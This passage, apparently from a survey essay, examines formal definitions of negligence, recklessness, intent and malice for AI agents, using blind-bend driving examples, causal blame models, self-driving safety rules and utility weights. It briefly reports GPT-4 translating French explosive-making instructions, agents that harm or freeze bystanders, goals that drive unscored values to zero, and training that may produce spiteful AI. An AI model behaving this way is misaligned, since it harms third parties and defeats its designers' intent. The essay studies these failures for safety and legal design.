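Each of these levels implies the weaker ones, as in the Code. A driver who knowingly ensures a crash also knows that he is not ensuring safety, and a driver who knows he is not ensuring safety is not knowingly ensuring it. Broersen also proves that his logic of action and knowledge is complete, meaning that every formula true in all such trees follows from a short list of axioms.

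Broersen's treatment of ignorance of the law is less convincing. The formulas above already rule out that excuse, because the violation follows whether or not *a* knows of the duty. Broersen adds a version in which *a* knowingly commits the violation, and says it incorporates the principle that ignorance of the law is no defence. But someone who did not know the law would not have a duty of this kind, so this version fits the principle only if the law presumes that everyone knows it.

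### Purpose, small risks and ignorance

Broersen leaves purpose for future research because his logic does not represent goals. In this logic, the malicious driver on the bend therefore counts only as reckless, since he does not know that he will hit anyone.

His definition of recklessness also covers every risk, however small. A driver who takes a risk of one in a billion is not knowingly ensuring safety, and neither is one who takes a risk of one in fifty. One of the axioms makes this worse because it implies that agents cannot know what others are choosing at the same moment. A driver who goes through a green light cannot know that the cross traffic will stop, so he too breaks the duty. If waiting behind the lorry also carries some tiny risk, every option on the bend violates the duty.

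The ambulance driver breaks the duty as well, though her risk is justified. Broersen could reply that his formulas only describe kinds of duty, and that lawmakers may exempt ambulances. But lawmakers would then have to decide which risks are justified, the hardest part of defining recklessness, without help from the logic.

A less obvious problem comes from the rules for knowledge. Broersen uses a standard system called S5, in which an agent that does not know something also knows that it does not know it:

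¬Kₐφ → Kₐ¬Kₐφ

The careless driver never thinks about oncoming cars. His overtaking does not ensure safety, and nobody can know something false, so he does not know that he is ensuring safety. By the S5 rule, he knows that he does not know this. But a driver who knows that he cannot rule out a crash is aware of a risk, and that awareness separates recklessness from negligence. The logic therefore cannot represent a driver who overlooks the danger, or one who is wrongly sure that the road is clear.

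The intermediate formula comes closer to what lawyers mean by recklessness, because the driver must know that overtaking does not guarantee safety. It would not apply to someone who cannot tell whether the road is one-way. But that person knows that he cannot tell, so he is still not negligent in the ordinary sense. Broersen classes negligence as strict liability, except that people can argue about what a normal person would have foreseen. This avoids describing a negligent person's state of mind, but it also drops the requirement that he failed to notice something.

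### Logics with belief and intention

Later work in the same tradition allows agents to have false beliefs. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) discusses an anaesthetist who treats a patient in urgent need of surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten in the previous eight hours. The patient ate a full meal an hour before he arrived, but the nurses' chart is wrong about this, so she gives him the drug and he dies. She caused his death, but she had good reason to hold the false belief she acted on.

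In this logic, an agent believes a statement if it gives that statement a probability of 1. The agent also has duties that depend on its beliefs. It ought to bring something about if every action with the highest expected value, according to its own probabilities, would do so. The values measure how good each history is, regardless of what the agent wants.

For the drivers at the bend, the logic implies, as Hand's formula does, that the reckless driver ought to wait and the ambulance driver ought to go. It also implies that a careless driver who is certain the road is clear ought, by his own beliefs, to overtake. The logic can therefore distinguish a justified risk from an unjustified one, and a driver who is aware of a risk from one who is not. It cannot distinguish the reckless driver from the indifferent one, because they assign the same probabilities and the logic does not take into account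 what each of them cares about.

Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, adds intention, written Iₐ. With φ now standing for the harm, an agent is responsible in the fullest sense if this is true:

Kₐ[a]φ ∧ Iₐ[a]φ ∧ ◇Kₐ[a]¬φ

Here [a] means "*a* sees to it that", ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "it was possible that". The formula is true if the agent knowingly and intentionally brought about the harm, and could knowingly have prevented it. Without the middle part, the formula describes someone who did harm knowingly but not on purpose. In a weaker version for omissions, the harm happened and the agent knew it was not preventing the harm, though it could have. This version fits the reckless driver well if he hits someone, since he could have waited.

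The logic fits the malicious driver less well. His chance of causing a crash is only one in fifty, so he does not *ensure* one, and the formula for intentional harm is false of him even when he succeeds. He counts only as someone who intentionally failed to prevent a crash. The logic also does not explain what makes a state of mind an intention, so the modeller has to supply each agent's intentions. One axiom implies that an agent intends whatever it knows to be inevitable.

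Because this logic has no probabilities, it gets some duties wrong. It rules out an action only if another is at least as good whatever happens, and better in some cases. Overtaking is better when the road is clear and waiting is better when it is not, so neither rules out the other. The driver therefore has no duty to wait, however likely a crash is. The 2021 logic avoids this result but has no intentions, and Ramírez Abarca proposes adding belief in future work.

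### A degree of blame

Causal models handle probability more naturally than logic does. A model of the bend might have variables for whether the driver overtakes, whether a car is coming and whether there is a crash, with an equation that makes the crash depend on the other two. An analyst can then set the first variable to "wait" and work out what would have happened.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the agent's probabilities and a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number which the agent tries to make as high as it can on average. They define how far an agent is to blame for an outcome by comparing its action with an alternative:

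degree of blame = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The increase in probability is how much more likely the action made the outcome. The cost includes effort, time and danger. The larger N is, the less the cost reduces blame, and N must be greater than the cost of any available action. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest that any of them gives.

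In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Doing nothing raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but Bob's degree of blame is close to 0 if N is only slightly more than the cost of Bob's life.

For the reckless driver, overtaking raises the probability of a crash from 0 to 0.02, and waiting would have cost him 5 units. If N is 100, his degree of blame is 0.02 × (100 − 5)/100 = 0.019. The indifferent driver has the same degree of blame, and so does the malicious driver, provided that the cost of waiting includes only the lost time and not the lost chance to hurt someone.

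The ambulance driver would lose 50 units by waiting, so her degree of blame is 0.02 × 50/100 = 0.01. That is about half the reckless driver's, although her risk was fully justified. A smaller N would lower it further but could never bring it to 0, because N must exceed every cost. The calculation also leaves out the 1,000 units of harm, so a driver who had the same chance of scratching a wing mirror would also score 0.019. Multiplying the score by the size of the harm would correct this, but the ambulance driver would still be partly to blame.

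The definition is more useful for negligence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would sometimes replace the agent's own probabilities with those the agent should have had, as when a man who drives after several beers sincerely thinks an accident unlikely, or a lazy doctor prescribes a drug without having read the warnings about it. The careless driver's degree of blame is 0 on his own estimate but 0.019 on a reasonable one. A court could therefore calculate blame on both estimates to distinguish a reckless driver, who is to blame on both, from a negligent one, who is to blame only on the reasonable estimate.

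Some people who plainly deserve blame are assigned little or none. Suppose that Jones poisons Smith, and that Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Black was certain to succeed, the poison made Smith's death no more likely, so Jones's degree of blame is 0 even though he meant to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result but point out that such certainty is unrealistic. They are less comfortable with the result for a group of fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. Each fisherman's own restraint would have made little difference, so each has a low degree of blame, though together they could have saved the fish.

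### What the agent was trying to achieve

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Their basic idea is that an agent intended an outcome if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. To apply the test, an analyst holds the outcome fixed at the value the action would give it and checks whether some alternative action is then at least as good for the agent.

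In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb under a table where his cousin Rufus will be having lunch with Sibella. He wants Rufus dead so that he can inherit. He intends Rufus's death, because he would not bother with the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. He does not intend Sibella's, because he would have planted the bomb even if it could not hurt her. But suppose he wants both of them dead, and either death would be reason enough to act. Then he would plant the bomb even if it made no difference to one of the deaths, so by this simple test he would intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if the bomb made no difference to any of them, he would have no reason to plant it.

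Suppose a crash is worth 500 units to the malicious driver, in addition to the 5 units he gains by saving time. Overtaking is then worth (0.02 × 500) + 5 = 15. If he could have the same chance of a crash without overtaking, waiting would be worth 10, and he would still overtake to save time. He loses his reason to overtake only if waiting would give him both the same chance of a crash and the saved time, so he intends both to crash and to save time. The reckless and indifferent drivers would wait if they could save the time anyway, so neither intends a crash.

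The hired killer, who wants the death only for his fee, also meets the test, because he would not act if the victim were going to die anyway and the client would still pay. The test therefore identifies purpose in the Code's sense, not malice. An analyst could separate the two by guaranteeing the fee instead of the death, which would stop the hired killer but not a man with a grudge. Applying the certainty test in the same model would separate the indifferent driver from the reckless one. The published definition includes neither step.

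Its results also depend on which variables the model contains. In one version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the single variable when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is sensible, but the analyst then has to determine part of what the agent was thinking before applying the test.

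*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects another fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which counts only the best possible outcome as intended. In the paper's example, a program recommends videos to maximise viewing time. It can choose addictive videos, but it gets its best result when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot influence. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the viewing that happens while the user is asleep, but not the viewing that its addictive videos produce. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite and more plausible answer, because under it an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect.

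Their definition applies to particular circumstances, so the malicious driver intentionally causes a crash only when a car is coming. In the other forty-nine cases out of fifty, he causes no crash. To convict him of an attempt, a court would have to look at what he would have caused if a car had come.

Ward and colleagues also give a version that does not need access to the agent's beliefs or utility function. The analyst guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply it to a program trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the program, it carried on to the far right, so it had not been trying to get the coin. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the one based on beliefs if the agent always responds optimally to changes and changes its behaviour only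 when it gains from it.

That assumption can fail for real systems. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped once he already had the knowledge. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

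### Harms known to be nearly certain

Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude known side effects from what an agent intends. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Under the Code, however, he destroys it knowingly.

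Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent to an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. Under the definition, the owner does not intend the deaths. English law could still treat them as intended, through what lawyers call oblique intent. In *R v Woollin*, the House of Lords held that a jury may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it.

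On Ashton's definition, an agent that intends one outcome also obliquely intends any side effect whose probability is above a threshold, C. This can be the overall probability or the probability given that the agent succeeds. The second option deals with an unreliable bomb with only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but if the owner gets his money, they will certainly have died. The definition does not use the agent's utility function, so a court could apply it without finding out in detail what the agent wanted. The definition also has the odd result that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which was his only alternative, but Ashton notices this and considers it unimportant.

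For any sensible threshold C, a driver who overtakes into oncoming headlights obliquely intends a crash, but one who sees only a 0.02 risk of crashing does not. Lowering C would not turn this into a definition of recklessness. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains that a single threshold cannot work because a 0.5 per cent chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5 per cent chance of killing someone.

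Small risks also add up when a program repeats them. If a program overtakes on a hundred such bends, its chance of causing at least one crash is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. After 228 bends the chance is above 99 per cent. The program therefore crosses the threshold for oblique intent within a few hundred bends if its whole driving policy is one act, but never comes near it if each bend is a separate act. Counting the whole policy as one act would condemn Simons's motorist, who can foresee an accident over a lifetime of careful driving, even though it may seem right for a program that overtakes on blind bends.

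The threshold also ignores justification. Suppose a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but the fire would kill them. The legal scholar J. C. Smith wanted a definition of oblique intent that would exclude such people. Ashton's formula excludes outcomes that the agent directly intends or is trying to prevent. But if the model has separate variables for injury and death, the injury is a nearly certain side effect, so under the formula the father obliquely intends it.

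Ashton thinks programmers will find it harder to prevent recklessness than to prevent intended harm. To rule out recklessness, they need an outside standard of acceptable risk, which may change, and a ranking of harms by severity. Some programs also learn by trial and error which actions pay off without predicting their consequences, so they have no estimate of the probability of harm to compare with a standard.

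A later set of slides, *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (Ashton, 2022), puts side effects into a wider scheme. The analyst first lists the outcomes the agent intends, then adds everything that has to happen for them to come about. Anything else the agent causes is a side effect. The agent's culpability for a side effect depends on whether it foresaw the harm and whether a reasonable person would have. The scheme separates recklessness from negligence in ordinary words, but gives no way to calculate whether a foreseen risk was justified.

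### Reckless companies

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a formal definition of recklessness for companies that use AI to find things out. A company might search its records and have a language model summarise the results, for example. Perrier gives each such procedure a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + T/T₀)

T is the time or expense that the procedure takes, and T₀ is a standard amount for the context. A company knows a fact if it has confirmed it with a procedure that scores above a threshold. It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a reliable test that takes little time or money. It is reckless if it relies on a procedure even though the company's own validation records show a dangerously low score. In Perrier's example, a maker of self-driving cars uses a vision system in snow, although engineers validated it only on data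 from sunny weather and it made many errors in simulated winter conditions.

This definition is practical because a court can look for the evidence in the company's files. It would also have given Mark Walters a better argument in his libel case against OpenAI. He could have relied on ChatGPT's measured error rate, without showing that anyone at the company knew about the false statement about him. He would still have needed a court to set the threshold.

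The score is a poor measure of recklessness because it combines accuracy with speed. A procedure that makes no errors but takes nine times the standard time scores only 0.1, so a company that waited for its results could count as reckless. A quick procedure that is wrong one time in five could score almost 0.8.

The score also measures how good a test is, not what its result is. In another of Perrier's examples, a medical device company has a reliable test that shows a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, above the limit of 0.05 per cent. Perrier rightly says that ignoring this result would be reckless. But because the test is fast and accurate, its score is high, and the formula for recklessness would not apply.

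A company that never tests its system is harder to classify as reckless or negligent. Perrier treats releasing a high-stakes system without any validation as evidence of recklessness, but calls a company negligent if it never checks its diagnostic program on other groups of patients. The first company may be more likely to realise that it is taking a risk, but the score cannot show whether it did.

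### Which failings the definitions cover

The table uses "knowledge" and "purpose" as the Model Penal Code defines them. An approach covers malice only if it can distinguish wanting harm for its own sake from causing harm as a means to something else.

| Approach | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge | Purpose | Indifference | Malice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broersen | Only as strict liability | Yes, but includes every risk | Yes | No | No | No |
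| Ramírez Abarca and Broersen | Partly, as false certainty | Yes, as acting against a duty based on one's own beliefs | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ramírez Abarca | Only as causing harm unknowingly | Only if harm follows, and without probabilities | Yes | Only if the agent ensures the harm | No | No |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes, using the probabilities the agent should have had | Partly, because justified risks still attract blame | Yes, as a probability close to 1 | Yes | No | No |
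| Ashton | In words only | In words only | Yes, above a threshold | Yes, using Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test | No | No |
| Ward and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Perrier (companies) | Partly, as a poor ability to find things out | Only as relying on an unreliable procedure | Yes | No | No | No |

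## Whether the differences can be written into an agent's goals and decisions

None of the approaches in the table captures indifference or malice, because none gives harm to others a weight of its own. Yaffe's model includes such a weight, *w*, which a programmer could put into a program's utility function. A decision rule that uses *w* can distinguish all five drivers on the blind bend.

### One rule for the five drivers

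If an agent attends fully to whatever risk it believes in, Yaffe's model comes down to one comparison. The agent acts when

gain > w × q × harm

The limits on w are the same as before for a driver who knows the odds on the bend. He takes the risk if w is below 0.25, and he overtakes even if he has seen headlights if w is below 0.005. If w is below 0, the right-hand side is negative, and a possible crash becomes a reason to overtake.

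The careless driver may care about strangers as much as he should (w = 1) but put the chance of a crash (q) at 0.001. He then compares a gain of 5 with an expected harm of 1 and goes. His only mistake is that his q is a twentieth of the true probability.

For a program with a known w and q, the failings can be defined like this:

- It is negligent if the gain exceeds q × harm on its own estimate, but not on a reasonable one.
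- It is reckless if q × harm exceeds the gain on its own estimate and it acts anyway.
- It is indifferent if it is reckless and its w is so low that it would act even with a q of 1, which is the certainty test.
- It is malicious if its w is below 0.

The ambulance driver is none of these, because her gain of 50 exceeds the expected harm of 20. The malicious driver's pleasure in a crash is counted in w rather than in his gain, so it cannot justify the risk.

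The limit for indifference depends on what the agent stands to gain. A driver with a w of 0.03 would stop for headlights if overtaking saved him 5 units, but not if it saved him 50. Only an agent with a w of 0 or less would ignore the harm for even the smallest gain.

### The choice to look first

Suppose a driver can edge out to see whether the road is clear before he decides to overtake, but doing so reduces his payoff by 1 unit. If he gives full weight to harm to others, he then overtakes if the road is clear and waits if it is not, so looking is worth (0.98 × 5) − 1 = 3.9. Waiting without looking is worth 0, and overtaking without looking is worth 5 − 20 = −15, so he looks.

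A driver with a w of 0 would overtake no matter what he saw. He never looks, because he would lose a unit by looking and his decision would stay the same.

The malicious driver on the original bend does not need to look either, because overtaking saves him time even if he hits nobody. But suppose he gains only from a crash, overtaking lowers his payoff by 3 units, and his w is −0.1. A crash is then worth 100 to him. Overtaking blind is worth (0.02 × 100) − 3 = −1, so he would rather stay behind the lorry. If he looks first, he can overtake only on the one occasion in fifty when somebody is coming. That is worth 0.02 × (100 − 3) − 1 = 0.94, so he looks in order to find somebody to hit.

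The table gives the value of each choice. Waiting is always worth 0.

| Driver | w | q | Go without looking | Look first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.02 | −15 | 3.9 | Looks |
| Ambulance driver (gain of 50) | 1 | 0.02 | 30 | 48 | Looks |
| Careless | 1 | 0.001 | 4 | 3.995 | Goes |
| Reckless | 0.1 | 0.02 | 3 | 3.9 | Looks |
| More reckless | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4.4 | 3.9 | Goes |
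| Indifferent | 0 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 | Goes |
| Malicious (no gain, cost of 3) | −0.1 | 0.02 | −1 | 0.94 | Looks |

A driver with a w of 0.1 would overtake blind if his only other option were to wait, but he will look first if looking is this easy. He stops looking only when his w falls below 0.055. An easy way to check the risk can therefore make a moderately selfish agent behave well, though it doesn't change how an indifferent one behaves.

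This suggests a definition of irresponsibility on a single occasion. An agent is irresponsible if it goes ahead without looking when an agent with full weight and a reasonable estimate of the risk would have looked. The estimate must be reasonable because the careless driver, by his own figures, is right not to look. The definition also covers the factory owner who refuses to see safety reports, even if nobody can show that he suspected a particular machine. It covers the ambulance driver too if she crosses the line without a glance that would have carried a penalty of 1 unit. Her risk is justified only when she has no easy way to reduce it.

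The malicious driver passes this test because he looks, so a workable definition must also require the agent to use what it learns as a full-weight agent would. Even that definition covers only part of irresponsibility as a trait. A programmer could measure how often a program fails to look when its role requires it, but nothing in the model represents answering for the results.

### Goals that leave other people out

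Hardly anyone would deliberately give a program a w of 0, but a designer can easily do so by accident by leaving other people out of its goal. Dario Amodei and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that a goal focused on one aspect of the world "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the harm such an omission can do. In its example, a program ranks posts for a website whose designer values the sum of four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designer scores the program only on revenue and engagement, because the other two are hard to measure.

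If no amount can fall below zero, the best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The program instead produces about 7.1 of each thing it is scored on and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Harming the community is not part of its goal, but well-being uses up resources that could raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when such a program settles on a final state, everything missing from its goal ends up at the lowest possible level. The designer can end up arbitrarily worse off if the omitted things can fall far enough and no feasible gain in one thing can make up for an unlimited loss of another.

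They also show that the designer can do better by periodically revising the goal as the losses appear. The designer who forgot about well-being may have been merely negligent, even though the program behaves as an indifferent agent would.

In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues put other agents back into the goal. Their program receives its own reward plus other agents' expected reward multiplied by a "caring coefficient", which corresponds to w. In one experiment, two simulated workers must each make a box in a factory with only one key. If the first worker leaves with the key, the second cannot finish and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first worker's score by 1 point and raises the second worker's score to −33.

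The decision rule predicts that the first worker will keep the key if the weight w is below 1/90, or about 0.011, because keeping it saves the first worker 1 point while the second loses 90. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report the same threshold. If w is above 1, the first worker lets the second use the key first. The first then loses 8 points and the second gains 8, so the total does not improve.

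In another example, a program weights a neighbour's interests ten times as heavily as its own. The neighbour hates people walking through his garden, so the program spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. Giving one person's interests a very high weight can therefore harm someone else. One version of the reward counts only losses compared with the starting position, so the program avoids harming others but gains nothing by helping them, which is closer to what the law of recklessness requires.

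These programs need information about what other agents want. A more recent approach measures how much control people have over what happens to them, whatever their aims. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in 400 randomly generated grid layouts and trained the assistant to help only the user. In 27 to 96 per cent of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and goal, the bystander had less control than if the assistant had acted at random.

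Both extremes came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The bystander lost control in 96 per cent of layouts when the assistant tried to infer the user's goal and serve it, and in 27 per cent when it tried to give the user as much control as possible. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with its work. The assistant's goal gave no weight to the bystander, though an onlooker might well take the repeated freezing for malice.

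Yang and colleagues also tried giving the user and the bystander equal weight. Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had reduced the bystander's control, the new goal increased it in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. They say there is "no ground truth" about whom to favour.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a goal that favours the people with the least power. Their program does not try to learn what each person wants, because people's goals change and may be impossible to identify from behaviour. It considers how many different goals each person could reach. Someone who can reliably reach any one of k goals has log₂ k units of power, so 4 reachable goals give 2 units and 16 give 4. The program then combines people's power in a way that penalises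 inequality:

combined power = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ × individual power))

The parameter ξ sets how strongly low individual power lowers the combined power. With ξ at 1, two people who have 2 units each give a combined power of 1. If one has 4 units and the other has none, the combined power is about −0.09, although they still have 4 units in total. A program with this goal could not easily offset the harm of trapping a bystander by giving its user more options. The proposal is theoretical so far, and the program would still need a good model of how people behave.

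Giving more weight to third parties can make language-model agents less helpful to one another. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team cut the share of harmful favours in trap cases from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of requests granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Some loss of this kind is expected under the decision rule, because a higher weight w rules out acts with small gains first.

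### Limits on risk

A programmer who does not trust the weight a program gives to others' harm can add a rule the program may not break. The simplest rule against recklessness forbids any act whose expected harm, as the program estimates it, exceeds the gain. On the bend, this rule forbids overtaking blind when q is 0.02. Even a program that gives others' harm no weight (w = 0) will then look first, because seeing a clear road would lower its estimate of the harm and allow it to overtake.

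The rule has the opposite effect when the program starts with a lower estimate. If q is 0.004, the expected harm is 4, which is below the gain of 5, so the rule allows the program to overtake. A full-weight program would still look, because looking is worth 3.98 and overtaking without looking is worth 1. For the program with a w of 0, overtaking without looking is worth 5, and looking could change its decision only by giving it bad news that would force it to wait. So it has the same incentive as the factory owner to avoid finding out. With these numbers, the problem arises whenever q is between about 0.001 and 0.005.

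Rules for self-driving cars can avoid this problem by not relying on the car's estimate of the odds. In 2017, three researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published the best-known set, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted to turn the legal duty of care into mathematics. They start from five rules:

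1. Stay far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way when another driver ignores it.
4. Drive cautiously wherever something could be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would lead to a different one.

They preferred rules to statistics because a statistical test would need too much driving. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car was a thousand times safer than a human driver, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever the planning software changed.

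The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

distance = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The car behind may accelerate at up to *a* while it responds, and must then brake at a rate of at least *b*. The rule assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than *B*. If both cars are moving at 20 metres per second, ρ is one second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the car in front could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the distance would rise to 81.5 metres.

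For cars approaching each other, the rule adds the two stopping distances. With the same figures, but gentler braking of 3 for the oncoming car, the total is about 183 metres. A driver on a blind bend can see much less road than that, so a car that follows the fourth rule would stay behind the lorry. To decide this, it needs no value for w and no estimate of how often cars come round the bend.

Whether a car breaks these rules depends on its conduct. A car that cuts in too closely breaks the second rule whether it ignored the danger or misjudged the gap, so "recklessly" in that rule covers negligence as well. The distance formula also doesn't include the reason a car is in a hurry, so an ambulance would have to wait too, unless a regulator set different parameters for it.

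Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose the parameters, because extremely cautious values would bring traffic to a halt. On a street with parked cars on both sides, Mobileye says, the safest car would crawl along in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out, but no human drives that slowly. The company therefore says regulators must formally define "reasonable risk". The question of what risk is reasonable also arises in Hand's formula and the Model Penal Code, but here regulators have to answer it with a number.

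Mobileye also separates failures of perception from failures of driving policy. Perception errors are clearly defined, since there either is a car ahead or there isn't, and fewer of them is always better. In the terms used here, perception supplies q, and the driving policy determines how the car acts on it. As *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, the five rules can't guarantee that a car keeps its distance from a vehicle it has failed to detect. The rules therefore protect against recklessness much better than they protect against carelessness.

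Engineers still use and extend the model, as in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026). But *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that the model can hold a car responsible for departing from the prescribed response even when the departure helped other road users.

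*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a more direct test, which replays a dangerous encounter with the other car's movements unchanged but replaces the tested car's braking with that of a reference driver based on a United Nations standard. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the tested car should have avoided it too. The test applies the reasonable person standard in a simulator and, like that standard, does not distinguish a car that failed to detect the danger from one that detected but ignored it.

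### Computing what was foreseeable

Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, want to apply Hand's formula to self-driving cars. They would take the burden, probability and loss from a model of how a reasonable self-driving car behaves, so a manufacturer could not escape liability just because its own car failed to predict the accident.

In their example, a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. Braking hard on a quiet residential street would raise the car's costs from 9,000 to 37,000, a burden of 28,000. Three seconds before the crash, the reasonable car would predict a 60 per cent chance of a death, a 25 per cent chance of a serious injury and a 15 per cent chance of no accident. Kraus and colleagues price these outcomes using American figures for the cost of road accidents, including $1,869,000 for a death. The expected loss is 1,162,965,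 far more than the burden, so they call the accident foreseeable.

On a busy highway, braking hard would make the vehicle behind hit the car and might kill its passengers. The burden of braking is therefore 1,878,000, which exceeds the expected loss of 868,190 two seconds before the crash. The paper calls this accident unforeseeable and the car's decision acceptable.

"Unforeseeable" is a misleading word for the highway case, because the reasonable car predicts a 45 per cent chance of killing the child. The formula measures whether a risk was justified, and here it shows only that the precaution would have been too burdensome. To distinguish a reckless car from a negligent one, a court would have to repeat the calculation with the car's own estimates.

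The result also depends on when the calculation starts. Four seconds before the crash on the residential street, the reasonable car predicts no accident, and the expected loss is 7,100. If the burden were still 28,000, the same accident would become unforeseeable. To address this, Kraus and colleagues suggest measuring at a point when the car can both predict the accident and prevent it. They leave open how to find that point, who should set the standard of a reasonable car, and what should count as a loss.

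### Goals that reward harm

Psychologists have long measured the weight that people put on others' outcomes, which they call social value orientation. In the standard test, a person makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing money or points with someone else. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives the formula, which turns the average amounts chosen for oneself and for the other person into an angle:

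angle = arctan ((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

Programmers can use the angle in a utility function. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) describes a self-driving car that multiplies its own utility by the cosine of the angle and a pedestrian's utility by the sine, then adds the results. Dividing this sum by the cosine shows that w is the tangent of the angle. A purely selfish agent has an angle of 0°, one that gives the other's utility full weight has an angle of 45°, and a malicious agent has a negative angle. The car's designers used only angles from 0° to 90°, so its written goal cannot be malicious.

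The usual categories are too coarse to separate the drivers on the bend. People with angles above 57.15° count as altruists, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as cooperative, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualists, and the rest as competitive. The individualist range corresponds to weights from about −0.21 to 0.41, so it includes the reckless driver (w = 0.1), the indifferent driver (w = 0) and the malicious driver (w = −0.1).

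A negative weight is not necessarily malice either. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gives language models personas based on these categories, and its competitive persona wants others to do badly and enjoys winning. A player who cares only about the margin of victory values his own points at 1 and his opponent's at −1. Someone who wants his own points and also hates his opponent might have the same utility function, so the two would make the same choices about dividing points. They would differ only after the game, when the first would have no reason to keep hurting his opponent.

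Simple weights of this kind are still used. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) trains programs to cooperate by combining such weights with a preference for fairness.

A programmer who never writes a negative weight may still end up with a malicious program, because training can produce goals that nobody wrote down. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examined this possibility in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how AI could cause extreme suffering. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Some spiteful agents are hostile to everyone, others only to a particular group or to those they think have wronged them. A single w describes only general hostility, so the other kinds need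 a weight that depends on who the victim is and what he has done.

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might produce spite:

- A reputation for spite can make threats more believable, so others give in.
- Some training directly rewards harming competitors.
- A program may copy vengeful behaviour from people.
- A habit that was useful in training may carry over badly to new situations.

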